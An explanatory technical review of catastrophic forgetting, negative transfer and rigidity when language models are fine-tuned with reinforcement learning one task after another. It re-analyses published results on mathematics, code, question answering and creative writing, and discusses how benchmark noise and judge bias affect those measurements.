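# Catastrophic forgetting in sequential fine-tuning of large language models: which tasks are lost and why

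## What sequential fine-tuning is and three ways a task can suffer

Sequential fine-tuning means training a pretrained language model on one task, then on a second, and so on, without mixing the data. Each stage starts from the weights (the numbers that training adjusts) left by the previous stage. Because all tasks share these weights, training on a later task can undo gains on earlier ones, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Some skills degrade more than others, and researchers disagree about which degrade most.

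### Pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Developers first pretrain a large language model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. The resulting base model tends to continue text rather than answer questions. Given "What is the capital of France?", it may well continue with the same question about Germany and Italy, an example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the later stages of training. Developers then use two main methods to turn the base model into an assistant.

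Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model on prompts that the developer has paired with good answers. Each update makes the tokens of those answers more probable. The loss function is the same as in pretraining, except that it excludes the prompt's tokens. The answers are fixed in advance and may be unlike anything the model would have written.

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model on its own output, with no correct text supplied. The model samples several answers to a prompt, a scoring procedure gives each one a number called a reward, and the update makes the higher-scored answers more likely.

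The RL algorithm that recurs in work on forgetting is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). GRPO never uses a raw score directly. It compares each answer with the other answers to the same prompt:

advantage of an answer = (its score − the group's mean score) ÷ the group's standard deviation

Suppose a model writes four answers to an arithmetic problem and only the first is right, so the scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Subtracting the mean from each score and dividing by the standard deviation gives the right answer an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The update then raises or lowers the probability of every token in an answer in proportion to its advantage. If all four answers had been right, every score would equal the mean and the model would learn nothing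 from the prompt. Now suppose the task is to write a short story, and another model scores four drafts 7, 6, 6 and 5. The advantages are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. A mediocre draft can therefore get a large positive advantage if the other three are worse. The normalisation also puts mathematics and writing on a similar scale, although a correctness score has only two values and a writing score may have no upper limit.

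Shao and colleagues also included a penalty for drifting from a fixed reference model. Some developers omit this penalty. *Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a report on a family of NVIDIA models, describes training without it and making a single update on each fresh group of answers.

### Verifiable and judge rewards

A verifiable reward is a score that a rule or test computes. In *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery*, Cai, Liang and colleagues (2026) score a mathematics response 1 if its final answer matches the reference answer and 0 otherwise. For code, the usual test is whether the program passes its unit tests.

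A judge reward is a score from another model. Developers use it where no single correct answer exists. One kind of judge is a reward model, which reads a prompt and an answer and returns a number. Wang and colleagues trained theirs on 82,000 pairs of answers, with one answer in each pair marked as better. The training assumes that the chance of one answer beating another depends only on the difference between their scores. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Omni-Thinker*, instead prompted a language model to compare two answers and return a verdict of preferred, tie or dispreferred.

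Both kinds of reward miss some errors. Wang and colleagues point out that a word-count checker gives full marks to a badly written summary if it is under the limit. Judges are poor at spotting wrong mathematics. When the team left mathematics prompts in its judge-scored stage, performance on the 2025 AIME, a competition exam, dropped by 2%.

Researchers often sort tasks the same way, into structured tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and coding, and open-ended tasks with many acceptable answers, such as creative writing and general chat. The division is rough because developers can partly choose which group a task belongs to. Li and colleagues made general question answering checkable by putting one correct answer and a set of plausible wrong ones into the prompt and then matching strings. The two groups also differ in both subject matter and kind of reward, so if writing turns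 out to be fragile, either could be the reason.

### Why developers train in stages

The obvious way to avoid forgetting is to mix all the tasks in every batch. Wang and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 were trained with RL on a mix of prompts from many domains. But developers often get new data late, and adding a good dataset to the mix after a long training run would mean repeating much of that run. A rule can also check a mathematical answer orders of magnitude faster than a machine can run a program against its tests, so the slow checks delay a mixed batch. Answer lengths vary widely between domains, as do the best length limits and learning settings. Training one domain at a time lets a developer tune each stage separately.

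These pipelines can be long. Wang and colleagues ran five RL stages after supervised fine-tuning: general human preference with a judge reward, then instruction following, mathematics, competitive programming and software engineering. The GLM-5 Team, at the Chinese developer Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, reports in *GLM-5* (2026) that it trained reasoning first, then agentic tasks (multi-step work with tools), then general RL. The two teams put general training at opposite ends of the sequence, though both had forgetting in mind. Wang and colleagues argue that moving from general to specialised domains keeps generic behaviour from overwriting specialised skills, and they report that later stages rarely lowered earlier scores. The GLM-5 Team added a distillation step, in which the model learns to imitate another model's outputs, specifically to prevent forgetting.

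Careful ordering alone has not eliminated forgetting. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reports that a well-chosen order causes much less forgetting than an arbitrary one, but that skills still drift as the number of training environments grows. Lambert describes a newer practice, now common though far from universal, of training separate specialist models and merging them into one by distillation. *GLM-5* combines sequential training with merging, so the newer practice has not fully replaced the older one.

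### Where the term comes from

Catastrophic forgetting is older than language models. In *Catastrophic interference in connectionist networks*, McCloskey and Cohen (1989) trained a small network on the addition facts involving one until it answered them all correctly, then trained it on the facts involving two. French (1999) reports in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* that correct answers on the first set fell from 100% to 20% within five learning trials, to 1% after five more, and to 0% by the fifteenth.

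Modern models seldom collapse like that, so the word "catastrophic" is mostly a holdover from earlier systems. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, compared almost 30 models with the checkpoints they were trained from and found mostly low to moderate forgetting. They tested the models with multiple-choice questions about knowledge and reasoning, so their results offer some reassurance about facts but little evidence about whether a model still writes well.

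### Forgetting, negative transfer and rigidity

Reports that one task "suffers" from training on another can mean three different things. In a hypothetical example where the two tasks are mathematics and writing, a pretrained model scores 60 on a writing test, and training on writing alone would raise its score to 75.

| Effect | Training | Comparison | Writing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgetting | Writing, then mathematics | Before and after the mathematics stage | 75, then 66 |
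| Negative transfer | Mathematics only | Before and after the mathematics stage | 60, then 55 |
| Rigidity | Mathematics, then writing | Final score against a model that had only writing training | 68 against 75 |

Forgetting is a loss on a task the model was trained on earlier. Negative transfer is a loss on a task the model was never fine-tuned on; here, the model writes worse than it did at the start. Rigidity is a shortfall in learning. In the last row, writing improves but ends up worse than it would have without the mathematics training. Cai and colleagues introduced this sense of the word in the phrase "reasoning rigidity" and tied it to token entropy, a measure of how spread out the model's next-token probabilities are.

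Writing comes first only in the first row. So the complaint that writing suffers when other tasks come before it must refer to negative transfer or rigidity, not forgetting. These two are easy to confuse because either can produce a low final score.

Telling them apart takes different experiments. To detect negative transfer, a researcher tests the starting model on writing, trains it on mathematics alone, and tests it on writing again. To detect rigidity, the researcher gives the same amount of writing training to the starting model and to the mathematics-trained model, then compares their writing scores. Cai and colleagues ran this second kind of comparison with chat and mathematics on Qwen-2.5-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model, making two passes over each domain's data. The model trained on mathematics and then chat scored 9.6 points lower on chat than a model trained only on chat. In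 the reverse order, the model scored 1.3 points lower on mathematics than a model trained only on mathematics. The two scores come from different benchmarks, so the gaps are not directly comparable, but the difference between them is large.

Even a clean rigidity experiment can hide some negative transfer. In the invented example, the final writing score falls 7 points short. Training on mathematics caused 5 points of that gap by lowering the writing score from 60 to 55 before the writing stage began. The writing stage then raised the score by 13 points instead of 15, and only this 2-point difference reflects a model that had become harder to teach. A researcher who reports the final gap without the writing score between the two stages cannot separate the two effects.

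Li and colleagues measured negative transfer by training copies of a Qwen model on one task each and recording how often each copy's creative writing beat GPT-4's. The starting model won 74.2% of the time. The win rate fell to 63.0% after training on question answering and 71.6% after coding, but stayed at 74.2% after mathematics. Their writing scores for whole training sequences have a standard deviation of about 2 points, so the drop after coding may be little more than noise, while the drop after question answering is clearly real. Li and colleagues collect these comparisons in a backward transfer matrix and use it to rank tasks by how "forgettable" they are. In the stricter vocabulary, the matrix's off-diagonal entries, measured on the starting model, are transfer to tasks it had not yet been fine-tuned on.

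Forgetting and rigidity call for opposite remedies. If writing is easily forgotten, a developer should train it last, but if mathematics makes writing harder to learn, writing should come first. Li and colleagues recommend finishing with writing, while Cai and colleagues recommend starting with chat.

### The claim that open-ended tasks are fragile

A common claim is that sequential training harms open-ended tasks more than structured ones. This could be true for some of the three effects and false for others. For instance, writing might be easily forgotten yet quick to learn after any other task. Because the claim also covers structured tasks, tests of mathematics and coding after a writing or chat stage matter as much as tests of writing.

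The figures above partly support it. Chat lost far more to rigidity than mathematics did, and writing fell by 11 points after training on question answering. But mathematics training did not affect writing in the same experiment, and it lowered question answering, which has checkable answers, from 41.5% to 37.9%.

A result from Wang and colleagues is harder to reconcile with the claim. After a supervised stage that included instruction-following data, their 8-billion-parameter reasoning model scored 66.3 on IFEval, a test in which a program checks whether an answer obeys explicit constraints. The next stage used rewards from a judge to train the model toward general human preference. Coding scores rose by more than 10 points, but IFEval fell to 45.5. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to overlap between the training prompts and the test's prompts, together with a judge whose preferences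 can conflict with strict constraints. Whatever the cause, the model partly forgot a checkable skill after training on an open-ended one.

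## How the damage one task does to another is measured

To find out what one task does to another, researchers test a model on every task after every stage of training and put the scores in a table. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, gave this table its usual form while training small image classifiers on 20 tasks in a row. Each time the model finished a task i, they tested it on all the tasks and wrote its accuracy on task j as R(i, j). Two averages summarise the table:

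backward transfer = average of R(last, j) − R(j, j), over every task j except the last

forward transfer = average of R(j − 1, j) − b(j), over every task j except the first

Here b(j) is the accuracy of a network with random weights on task j. For a language model, the pretrained model's score is the natural substitute. In the previous section's invented example, writing rose from 60 to 75 with its own training and fell to 66 after mathematics, so backward transfer is 66 − 75 = −9. When mathematics came first, writing fell from 60 to 55 before any training on it, so forward transfer is −5. Negative backward transfer is forgetting, and negative forward transfer is what the previous section called negative transfer. Neither average measures rigidity. For example, a model that learned little writing and kept all of it would have a backward transfer of zero.

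A forgetting score depends on the amount of training as well as on the pair of tasks. On rotated images of handwritten digits, an ordinary network had a backward transfer of −0.08 after one pass over each task's data, −0.25 after two passes and −0.40 after five.

### A matrix built from single-task runs

The *Omni-Thinker* team used a variant that needs no sequences. They trained a separate copy of the starting model on each task i and tested every copy on every task j:

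entry (i, j) = log(accuracy on j after training on i) − log(accuracy on j before)

The paper's printed equation has an i where it should have a j. The difference between two logarithms is the logarithm of a ratio, so an entry of −0.16 means the score fell to about 85% of its earlier value, and an entry near zero roughly equals the fractional change in the score. The team adds up the entries for each tested task to measure how "forgettable" it is, and trains the least forgettable tasks first.

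The logarithms can also be used to forecast a model's score after a sequence of tasks. A model trained only on writing wins about 78.4% of its comparisons. Training on question answering multiplies the starting model's writing score by 63.0/74.2, or 0.85, so the forecast for writing followed by question answering is 78.4 × 0.85, or about 66.6%. This assumes that question answering lowers the writing score by the same proportion whether or not the model has already been trained on writing. If it does, four training runs are enough to rank all 24 orders of four tasks. Otherwise, the matrix measures negative transfer and provides little information about forgetting.

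### Omni-Thinker's four tasks

The team started with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which its developer had already fine-tuned as an assistant. They trained each copy with GRPO for three passes over one task's data, sampling 16 answers to each prompt and omitting the penalty for drifting from a reference model.

Mathematics, coding and question answering had verifiable rewards, and a program scored zero if it failed any unit test. For creative writing, GPT-4.1 mini judged the model's text against a reference text, giving 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. In all four tasks, the model also earned a smaller reward for putting its reasoning and answer inside the right tags.

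The mathematics test score is an average over six problem sets, and the question-answering score covers 14 subjects from MMLU-Pro. The code score is the average of BigCodeBench and the LiveCodeBench problems that appeared after the model's training data ended. The writing score is the win rate against old GPT-4 answers on two subsets of MT-Bench, a set of conversation prompts.

The table below gives each copy's score on each test, with the matrix entry in brackets. For example, the entry for writing after question answering is log 63.0 − log 74.2 = 4.143 − 4.307 = −0.16.

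| Copy trained on | Mathematics | Question answering | Code | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 55.5 | 41.5 | 29.6 | 74.2 |
| Mathematics | 56.9 | 37.9 (−0.09) | 29.9 (+0.01) | 74.2 (0.00) |
| Question answering | 55.1 (−0.01) | 51.3 | 30.5 (+0.03) | 63.0 (−0.16) |
| Code | 55.1 (−0.01) | 40.1 (−0.03) | 36.1 | 71.6 (−0.04) |
| Writing | 56.0 (+0.01) | 42.0 (+0.01) | 30.1 (+0.02) | 78.3 |
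| Sum of bracketed entries | −0.01 | −0.11 | +0.06 | −0.20 |

The claimed asymmetry comes from the bottom row, where writing loses most, mathematics is nearly unaffected and code gains a little. But about four fifths of writing's loss comes from question answering, a task with checkable answers, and the rest comes from coding, with none from mathematics. Question answering has the second largest loss, most of it from mathematics. A split between structured and open-ended tasks does not describe this pattern well. Writing is also the only open-ended task in the matrix, so any peculiarity of the writing test would look like a property of open-ended tasks in general.

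The entries also don't reflect how much the model learned from the new task. Question-answering training raised the question-answering score by 9.8 points and lowered the writing score by 11.2. Mathematics training lowered the question-answering score by only 3.6 points, but it raised the mathematics score by just 1.4, so it did more damage per point gained.

Some of the damage may not be lost knowledge. After mathematics training, scores fell in all 14 MMLU-Pro subjects. The mathematics score fell from 55.4 to 50.4, even though the average on the six mathematics sets rose. A change in how the model reads MMLU-Pro questions or states its answers therefore seems more likely than a loss of mathematical ability. The team found that format alone can matter a great deal. A copy trained to write out full answers scored 51% on free-form MMLU-Pro questions, against 41% for a copy trained to pick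 a letter.

### Three checks on the matrix

The first problem is that some benchmarks are small. One of the six mathematics sets, the 2024 AIME, has only 30 problems but counts as much in the average as sets with hundreds. The starting model scored 18.0 on it, and every trained copy scored lower, including the one trained on mathematics, which scored 14.7. Without the AIME, the mathematics average would have risen slightly after each of the other three tasks. Whether the mathematics column shows a gain or a loss depends on about one problem in 30, so the column is best read as zero.

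The *Omni-Thinker* forecasts for all 24 task orders should follow from the same matrix, but they do not quite match it either. The forecast for writing is 78.4 when it comes last and 75.7 when only mathematics follows, a loss of about 3%, while the single-task scores show no loss (74.2 before and after mathematics). The gap is much larger for question answering, where the same comparison gives forecasts of 51.3 and 39.0, a loss of 24%, against 9% in the single-task scores. Column sums rebuilt from the forecasts are about −0.28 for question answering and −0.23 for writing, which makes question answering, a task with checkable answers, the most forgettable of the four. The 24% loss looks closer to the truth, because the question-answering score ended near the low forecast in the sequences the team actually ran with that task first.

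The results differ even more on the validation set, a separate batch of prompts that the team used to choose the order. The forecast score for writing there is 32.6 when writing is trained last and 35.4 when mathematics and question answering follow it, so writing gains from later training. Separating the effects gives a gain of about 8% from mathematics, almost no change from question answering and a loss of about 6% from coding. Writing's column sum is then +0.03 instead of −0.20. The large loss from question answering, which was most of the evidence that writing is fragile, does not appear. The validation scores are near 33 and the test scores near 78, so the prompts or the competing answers must differ, and that difference was enough to remove the effect.

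### How far a writing score moves by chance

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced MT-Bench, which has only ten two-turn questions in each of its eight categories. Two categories therefore contain 40 turns, and a single turn that flips from win to loss lowers the win rate by 2.5 percentage points. The second turn may not mainly test writing. One sample prompt asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii, and the follow-up asks for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A. A model could write as well as before and still lose that turn because it had become worse at following constraints.

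Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random sample from all the questions someone might have asked. For scores of 0 or 1, the standard error, which is the typical distance between the measured average and the true one, is

standard error = √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

where p is the average score and n is the number of independent questions. A win rate of 74.2% over 40 turns gives 6.9 points. The two turns of a conversation are not independent, however, and if they always rose and fell together the effective n would be 20 and the error 9.8 points. Miller found that allowing for such groups tripled the standard error on one reading test. Ties pull the other way, and so does averaging several answers per prompt, which the team probably did, since a score of 74.2 is impossible with one verdict on each of 40 turns. Averaging has limits, though. In Miller's worked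 example it can remove at most two thirds of the variance, because the choice of questions supplies the rest.

Comparing two models on the same prompts is more precise than comparing two separate averages, because a hard prompt is usually hard for both. The standard error of the difference is then

√(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2 × SE₁ × SE₂ × correlation)

The standard errors of the scores before and after training on question answering are 6.9 and 7.6 points. With a correlation of 0.5 between the models' scores, the standard error of the difference is about 7.3 points. The drop of 11.2 points is 1.5 times that, below the 1.96 needed for significance at the usual 95% level.

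The previous section called this drop clearly real because the team's writing scores varied by about 2 points when the prompts stayed the same. The loss on these 20 prompts is therefore probably genuine. But the score could vary by 7 points with 20 other writing prompts, so a general loss of writing skill is plausible but unproven. The drop of 2.6 points after coding is only slightly larger than the 2-point margin and well within the 7-point one.

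Benchmarks differ widely in how well they can tell models apart. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) counted the pairs among 20 leading models that a benchmark could separate with confidence, meaning that the two models' 95% intervals did not overlap. The full MT-Bench separated 22.6% of the pairs, while the paper's own 500-prompt benchmark, Arena-Hard-Auto, separated 87.4%. The paper singles out checkpoints from the same training run as a hard case, and these are close to what a forgetting experiment compares.

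### The judge as a source of error

A writing score also depends on which model judges the answers. Zheng and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 for two answers to each first-turn MT-Bench question and had judges compare them in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both ways in only 65% of cases, and otherwise usually favoured whichever answer came first. This was a hard test because the two answers were very similar. Counting a win only when the judge prefers the same answer in both orders removes most of the problem.

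A judge's bias toward longer answers is harder to correct for. When the researchers padded 23 answers by repeating a list in new words, GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 preferred the padded version 91.3% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 8.7% of the time. If training on short factual answers makes a model's stories shorter, a judge that favors longer answers will score them lower even where a human reader would see no loss of writing skill. *Omni-Thinker* does not report the length of the stories, so length bias remains a possible explanation for the drop after question answering.

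The overall case for model judges is still fairly strong. Leaving out ties, GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 85% of MT-Bench verdicts, and the experts agreed with each other on 81%. But GPT-4's agreement with the experts ranged from about 70% when the two models being compared were close in quality to nearly 100% when one was much better.

Newer judges are more consistent, but their verdicts still vary. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro judged 50 pairs of answers ten times each with its sampling randomness set to zero. Its verdict changed on 20% of the pairs, though the overall winner was the same in all ten rounds. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports 86% agreement between a judge's repeated verdicts and 76% agreement between different judges, and suggests that the choice of judge may do more harm than a judge's own randomness. Repeating the verdicts would reduce the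 randomness but not the effect of which judge was chosen.

### Comparing a win rate with an accuracy

Even with perfect measurements, the writing column would be hard to compare with the others. Those columns use accuracy, the share of problems a model solves, while writing is scored by win rate, which depends on the opponent. Changing the opponent therefore changes the size of the ratio.

In the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of turning pairwise verdicts into strengths, the odds that one model beats another equal the ratio of their strengths. A fall in win rate from 74.2% to 63.0% lowers the odds from 2.88 to 1.70, so the model has lost about 41% of its strength. Against a stronger opponent that the model initially beat 33% of the time, the same loss of strength would lower its win rate to about 23%, and the matrix entry would be −0.38 instead of −0.16. Against an opponent it initially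 beat 95% of the time, the entry would be only −0.03. The choice of opponent alone could therefore change writing from the most forgettable of the four tasks to one less forgettable than question answering.

Accuracies have a milder version of the same problem, because a ratio exaggerates changes on hard tests, where scores are low. After question-answering training, LiveCodeBench rose 1.1 points, from 12.7 to 13.8, and BigCodeBench rose 0.6 points, from 46.5 to 47.1. The log changes were 0.08 and 0.01, which makes the difference between the two gains look much larger. A noisy judge also distorts the measurement, making real changes look smaller because its random verdicts pull every win rate towards 50%.

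One remedy is to divide each change by its standard error. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) describes this z-score for comparing two models and recommends always pairing their results by question, since this takes no extra work. The z-score shows whether a change is distinguishable from noise on either kind of test, but not whether losing 11 points of win rate matters more to a user than losing 4 points of accuracy.

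### What a fair test would need

The first improvement is to use more prompts, and the number needed depends on the size of the drop. With one verdict per prompt and the same correlation of 0.5, a drop of 11 points needs about 65 independent prompts to reach the 95% threshold. A drop of 2.6 points, like the one after coding, needs about 1,100. The prompts should come from several writing benchmarks with different opponents and judges, so that a loss on one can be checked against the rest. Arena-Hard-Auto would not be enough on its own, because its prompts were selected mostly for technical problem-solving.

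Training each copy more than once matters as much. Testing one copy repeatedly shows how much its answers vary, but a second training run on the same data could produce a different copy. *Omni-Thinker* gives its single-task scores without a spread. *MARO* (2026), a paper on question answering over Korean policy documents, cites evidence that reported gains on small benchmarks can fall within run-to-run variation, and its experiments generate each configuration three times. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a null test that compares two samples from the same model. Any difference between them is noise, which a loss after training has to exceed. It also cites a finding that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40 to 60% too small.

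Finally, separating the three effects requires baseline scores from the starting model, from separate copies each given the same amount of training on a single task, and from the sequentially trained model on every task between stages.

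## Which tasks lost ground when models were trained in sequence

Cai and colleagues come closest to the fair test described in the previous section. They trained copies of Qwen-2.5-7B on chat alone, on mathematics alone, and on one task after the other in both orders, then tested every copy on both tasks. Their scores allow separate estimates of forgetting and rigidity for each task.

### Chat and mathematics in both orders

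The team started from a base model with no supervised fine-tuning. The chat data were 7,544 requests from real users, including some for stories and code, and a reward model scored the answers. The mathematics data were 8,523 school and competition problems, with a reward for correct answers.

The mathematics score averages three tests: GSM8K (school word problems), MATH500 (competition problems) and the 2024 AIME. The chat score averages three others. WildBench compares the model's answers with GPT-4's on a scale from −100 to 100. AlpacaEval 2 reports a win rate against another GPT-4 model, corrected for answer length. Creative Writing V3 has the model write 96 story chapters, which Claude Sonnet 4 scores from 0 to 100.

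In the table below, "alone" means a copy that had the same number of passes over that task's data and no other training.

| Order (passes over the data) | Chat alone | Chat at the end | Mathematics alone | Mathematics at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat (2), mathematics (2) | 47.9 | 41.0 | 61.3 | 60.4 |
| Chat (4), mathematics (2) | 50.7 | 47.2 | 61.3 | 61.6 |
| Chat (4), mathematics (4) | 50.7 | 40.3 | 60.3 | 60.0 |
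| Mathematics (2), chat (2) | 47.9 | 38.3 | 61.3 | 60.0 |
| Mathematics (4), chat (2) | 47.9 | 39.3 | 60.3 | 60.9 |

With two passes per task, chat fell from 47.9 to 41.0 when mathematics followed it, a loss of 6.9 points to forgetting. When mathematics came first, chat reached only 38.3, a loss of 9.6 points to rigidity. Mathematics lost 1.3 points to forgetting (61.3 to 60.0) and 0.9 to rigidity (60.4 against 61.3). The paper's main text gives 1.3 as the rigidity figure, and the first section of this report repeated it, but in the full results 1.3 is the forgetting figure.

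The mathematics gaps are small enough to be noise, so they are not good evidence that training on chat first made mathematics harder to learn. AIME makes up a third of the average but has only 30 problems. The copy trained only on mathematics scored 15.0 on it and the chat-first copy 10.8, a difference of about one problem. The chat-first copy did slightly better on the two larger tests, MATH500 (78.2 against 77.2) and GSM8K (92.2 against 91.8).

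Comparing only the final scores of the two orders would have hidden most of this. A task that comes first ends at its "alone" score minus its forgetting, and a task that comes last ends at its "alone" score minus its rigidity. Therefore:

score when trained first − score when trained last = rigidity − forgetting

For chat on Qwen, the difference is 9.6 − 6.9 = 2.7. Chat did slightly better when it was trained first, but both losses were much larger than the gap between them.

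Llama-3.1-8B gave a different result with the same two tasks. Its final chat score was −0.1 when chat came first and 31.0 when chat came last, compared with 29.2 for a copy trained only on chat. Forgetting was therefore 29.3 points, and rigidity was −1.8, meaning that chat did slightly better after mathematics than alone. Mathematics ended at 32.1 when it came first and 36.0 when it came last, so its forgetting exceeded its rigidity by 3.9 points. Averaged over all the team's tests, chat first was the better order for Qwen (42.0 against 39.7) but the worse one for Llama (21.5 against 27.9), so only the Qwen results support the advice to start with chat.

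### Creative writing inside the chat average

The −0.1 on Llama is the average of −35.0 on WildBench, 6.5 on AlpacaEval 2 and 28.3 on Creative Writing V3, so it does not mean that the model had lost all ability to chat. The chat-only copy scored 35.6, 15.6 and 36.3 on the same benchmarks. WildBench accounts for about 80% of the loss, partly because its scale is twice as wide as the others. Converting it to a scale from 0 to 100 reduces the average loss from 29.3 points to 17.5, which is still large.

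On Qwen, creative writing behaved differently from the rest of chat. It scored 41.7 after chat training alone, 40.1 when mathematics training followed, and 43.9 when mathematics came first, so it showed 1.6 points of forgetting and no rigidity. Most of chat's 9.6 points of rigidity came from AlpacaEval 2, where the score was 57.2 with chat training alone and 35.4 when mathematics came first.

It is hard to know how much of the 22-point gap on AlpacaEval 2 would remain if the models were trained again, because each method has only one score. The test has 805 prompts, so the choice of prompts should move a win rate by only about 2 points. But in its main comparison, the team trained Qwen on chat and mathematics in six ways, some sequential and some mixed, and the AlpacaEval 2 scores ranged from 26.2 to 62.5. Creative writing scores ranged only from 39.0 to 44.2.

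Creative writing lost more ground when training ran longer. Four passes of chat raised its score to 47.6. Two passes of mathematics then lowered it to 40.4, and four passes to 36.4. A copy that had four passes of mathematics and no chat training scored 30.9, so the longest sequence removed about two thirds of the advantage from chat training. The two-pass and four-pass chat models both scored near 40 after two passes of mathematics, so the extra writing skill from longer chat training was lost.

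This is reasonable evidence that writing can be forgotten, but weaker evidence that it is hard to learn after mathematics. The model acquired its assistant behaviour through the same short RL runs.

### When a third task follows

Mathematics performance seemed to hold up in the two-task runs, but not after a third stage was added. Cai and colleagues extended both Qwen sequences with instruction-following training on 7,930 prompts whose constraints a program can check. The reward was the share of constraints that an answer satisfied.

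| Order | Mathematics | Chat | Instruction following | General tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat, mathematics | 60.4 | 41.0 | 24.4 | 36.5 |
| Chat, mathematics, instructions | 59.9 | 31.5 | 39.2 | 30.4 |
| Mathematics, chat | 60.0 | 38.3 | 24.8 | 30.8 |
| Mathematics, chat, instructions | 0.9 | 20.3 | 26.2 | 35.3 |

In the first sequence, the extra stage lowered the chat score by almost 10 points and left mathematics nearly unchanged. In the second, mathematics fell from 60.0 to 0.9 and chat fell by 18 points. Instruction following improved by only 1.4 points, compared with 14.8 in the first sequence.

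A score of 0.9 on a set of tests that includes school word problems is too low to reflect lost mathematical ability alone. The same model's score on the general tests, which cover factual knowledge and logic puzzles, rose during the third stage to 35.3. More likely, the model stopped giving its answers in a form that the mathematics checker accepts. Cai and colleagues attribute the result to "mode interference", their general name for competition between domains. The run may also have simply gone wrong, since the model scored poorly on instruction following too.

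Their preliminary experiments make the format explanation more plausible. When the mathematics reward depended only on correctness, the score rose quickly in the first stage and then dropped drastically during chat training. A stricter reward also required the model to put its reasoning and response inside the right tags in the right order. With this reward, mathematics improved more slowly at first but kept improving during chat training. A looser rule, which allowed the tags in any order, did not give stable scores. The loss of only 1.3 points in the main experiment thus depends on the strict tag rule, and without it mathematics could be the more fragile of the two tasks.

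### Four tasks in a row on a reasoning model

Mathematics also lost the most ground in a longer sequence. *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair* (Ding, Xiong and Yang, 2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking on code, mathematics, question answering and creative writing, in that order. The model has four billion parameters, and its developer had already trained it to reason at length before answering. *Omni-Thinker* recommends this order, which puts the supposedly most easily forgotten task last.

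Each task had 5,120 training prompts. The team trained each stage until the score stopped improving and kept the checkpoint that did best on a small validation set for the current task. Rewards for mathematics and question answering depended on whether the answer was correct, and rewards for code on the share of tests passed. For writing, the reward came from a larger Qwen model that compared each text with a reference.

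The mathematics score averages five sets of competition problems. The code score comes from 175 recent LiveCodeBench problems, and the question-answering scores come from SuperGPQA and MMLU-Pro, two sets of hard questions across many subjects. For WritingBench, the judge marks a text on several criteria.

| Test | Start | After code | After mathematics | After question answering | After writing | Trained alone |
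|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 29.57 | 52.67 | 50.69 | 50.99 | 50.47 | 52.67 |
| Mathematics | 43.19 | 59.63 | 66.49 | 59.90 | 57.66 | 66.84 |
| Question answering | 60.64 | 60.89 | 60.52 | 62.34 | 62.34 | 63.31 |
| Writing | 82.44 | 82.40 | 81.44 | 81.79 | 86.52 | 86.24 |

The mathematics score fell 8.8 points after the mathematics stage, 6.6 during the question-answering stage and 2.2 during the writing stage. It ended at 57.66, below the 59.63 it had reached before any mathematics training. Scores on all five competition sets fell in both stages. One of the five was also the validation set for mathematics, but the average of the other four fell by a similar amount, from 66.48 to 58.06.

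Code scores lost 2.2 of the 23.1 points they had gained, and almost all of that loss came during mathematics training. Question-answering scores did not change during the writing stage, the only stage after question-answering training.

Rigidity was close to zero throughout. Mathematics scored 66.49 when trained after code and 66.84 when trained alone, while writing scored 86.52 after three other tasks and 86.24 alone. Question answering scored about one point lower than when trained alone. On this model, nothing suggests that earlier training on checkable tasks makes writing harder to learn.

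Negative transfer to writing was also small. When the starting model was trained on one task at a time, code did not change its writing score, question answering lowered it by 0.7, and mathematics lowered it by 1.1. Training on writing lowered the mathematics score by 3.4 and the code score by 1.4.

These writing losses are small, but writing training adds only 3.8 points on this test, so a loss of 1.1 is more than a quarter of the gain. The same judge scored writing in training and in the final test, so the gain partly measures how well the model learned that judge's preferences. In Ding and colleagues' one measurement of how well writing holds up under later training, a short second stage of mathematics after the original four stages lowered the writing score from 86.52 to 85.96. That loss is small, but the extra stage lasted only 135 updates, and no other single task followed writing.

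### Damage that depends on what came before

Two shorter sequences on the same model show how much the order of training matters. When mathematics followed question answering, the question-answering score fell only from 63.31 to 63.00, and mathematics reached 65.33, about 1.5 points below its score when trained alone. In the reverse order, mathematics had lost 6.6 points. When writing directly followed mathematics, the mathematics score rose slightly, from 66.84 to 67.16. When writing came after the question-answering stage, however, the mathematics score had fallen by 2.2 points.

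When Ding and colleagues trained the starting model on question answering alone, its mathematics score rose by 12.1 points, from 43.19 to 55.31. A question-answering stage after mathematics training instead lowered the score by 6.6 points.

This undercuts the backward transfer matrix, whose forecasts assume a constant effect. Applying the *Omni-Thinker* method to the single-task scores of Ding and colleagues gives these column sums:

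| Tested task | Sum of log changes from the other three tasks |
|---|---|
| Mathematics | +0.49 |
| Code | +0.19 |
| Question answering | 0.00 |
| Writing | −0.02 |

By this measure, mathematics is forgotten least of the four tasks and should be trained first. The matrix predicts a mathematics score of 66.84 × 1.28 × 0.92, or about 79, after training on mathematics, then question answering, then writing. In the actual sequence, mathematics ended at 57.66. The matrix ranked the tasks almost in reverse because it measured how much an undertrained model benefits from any further reasoning practice.

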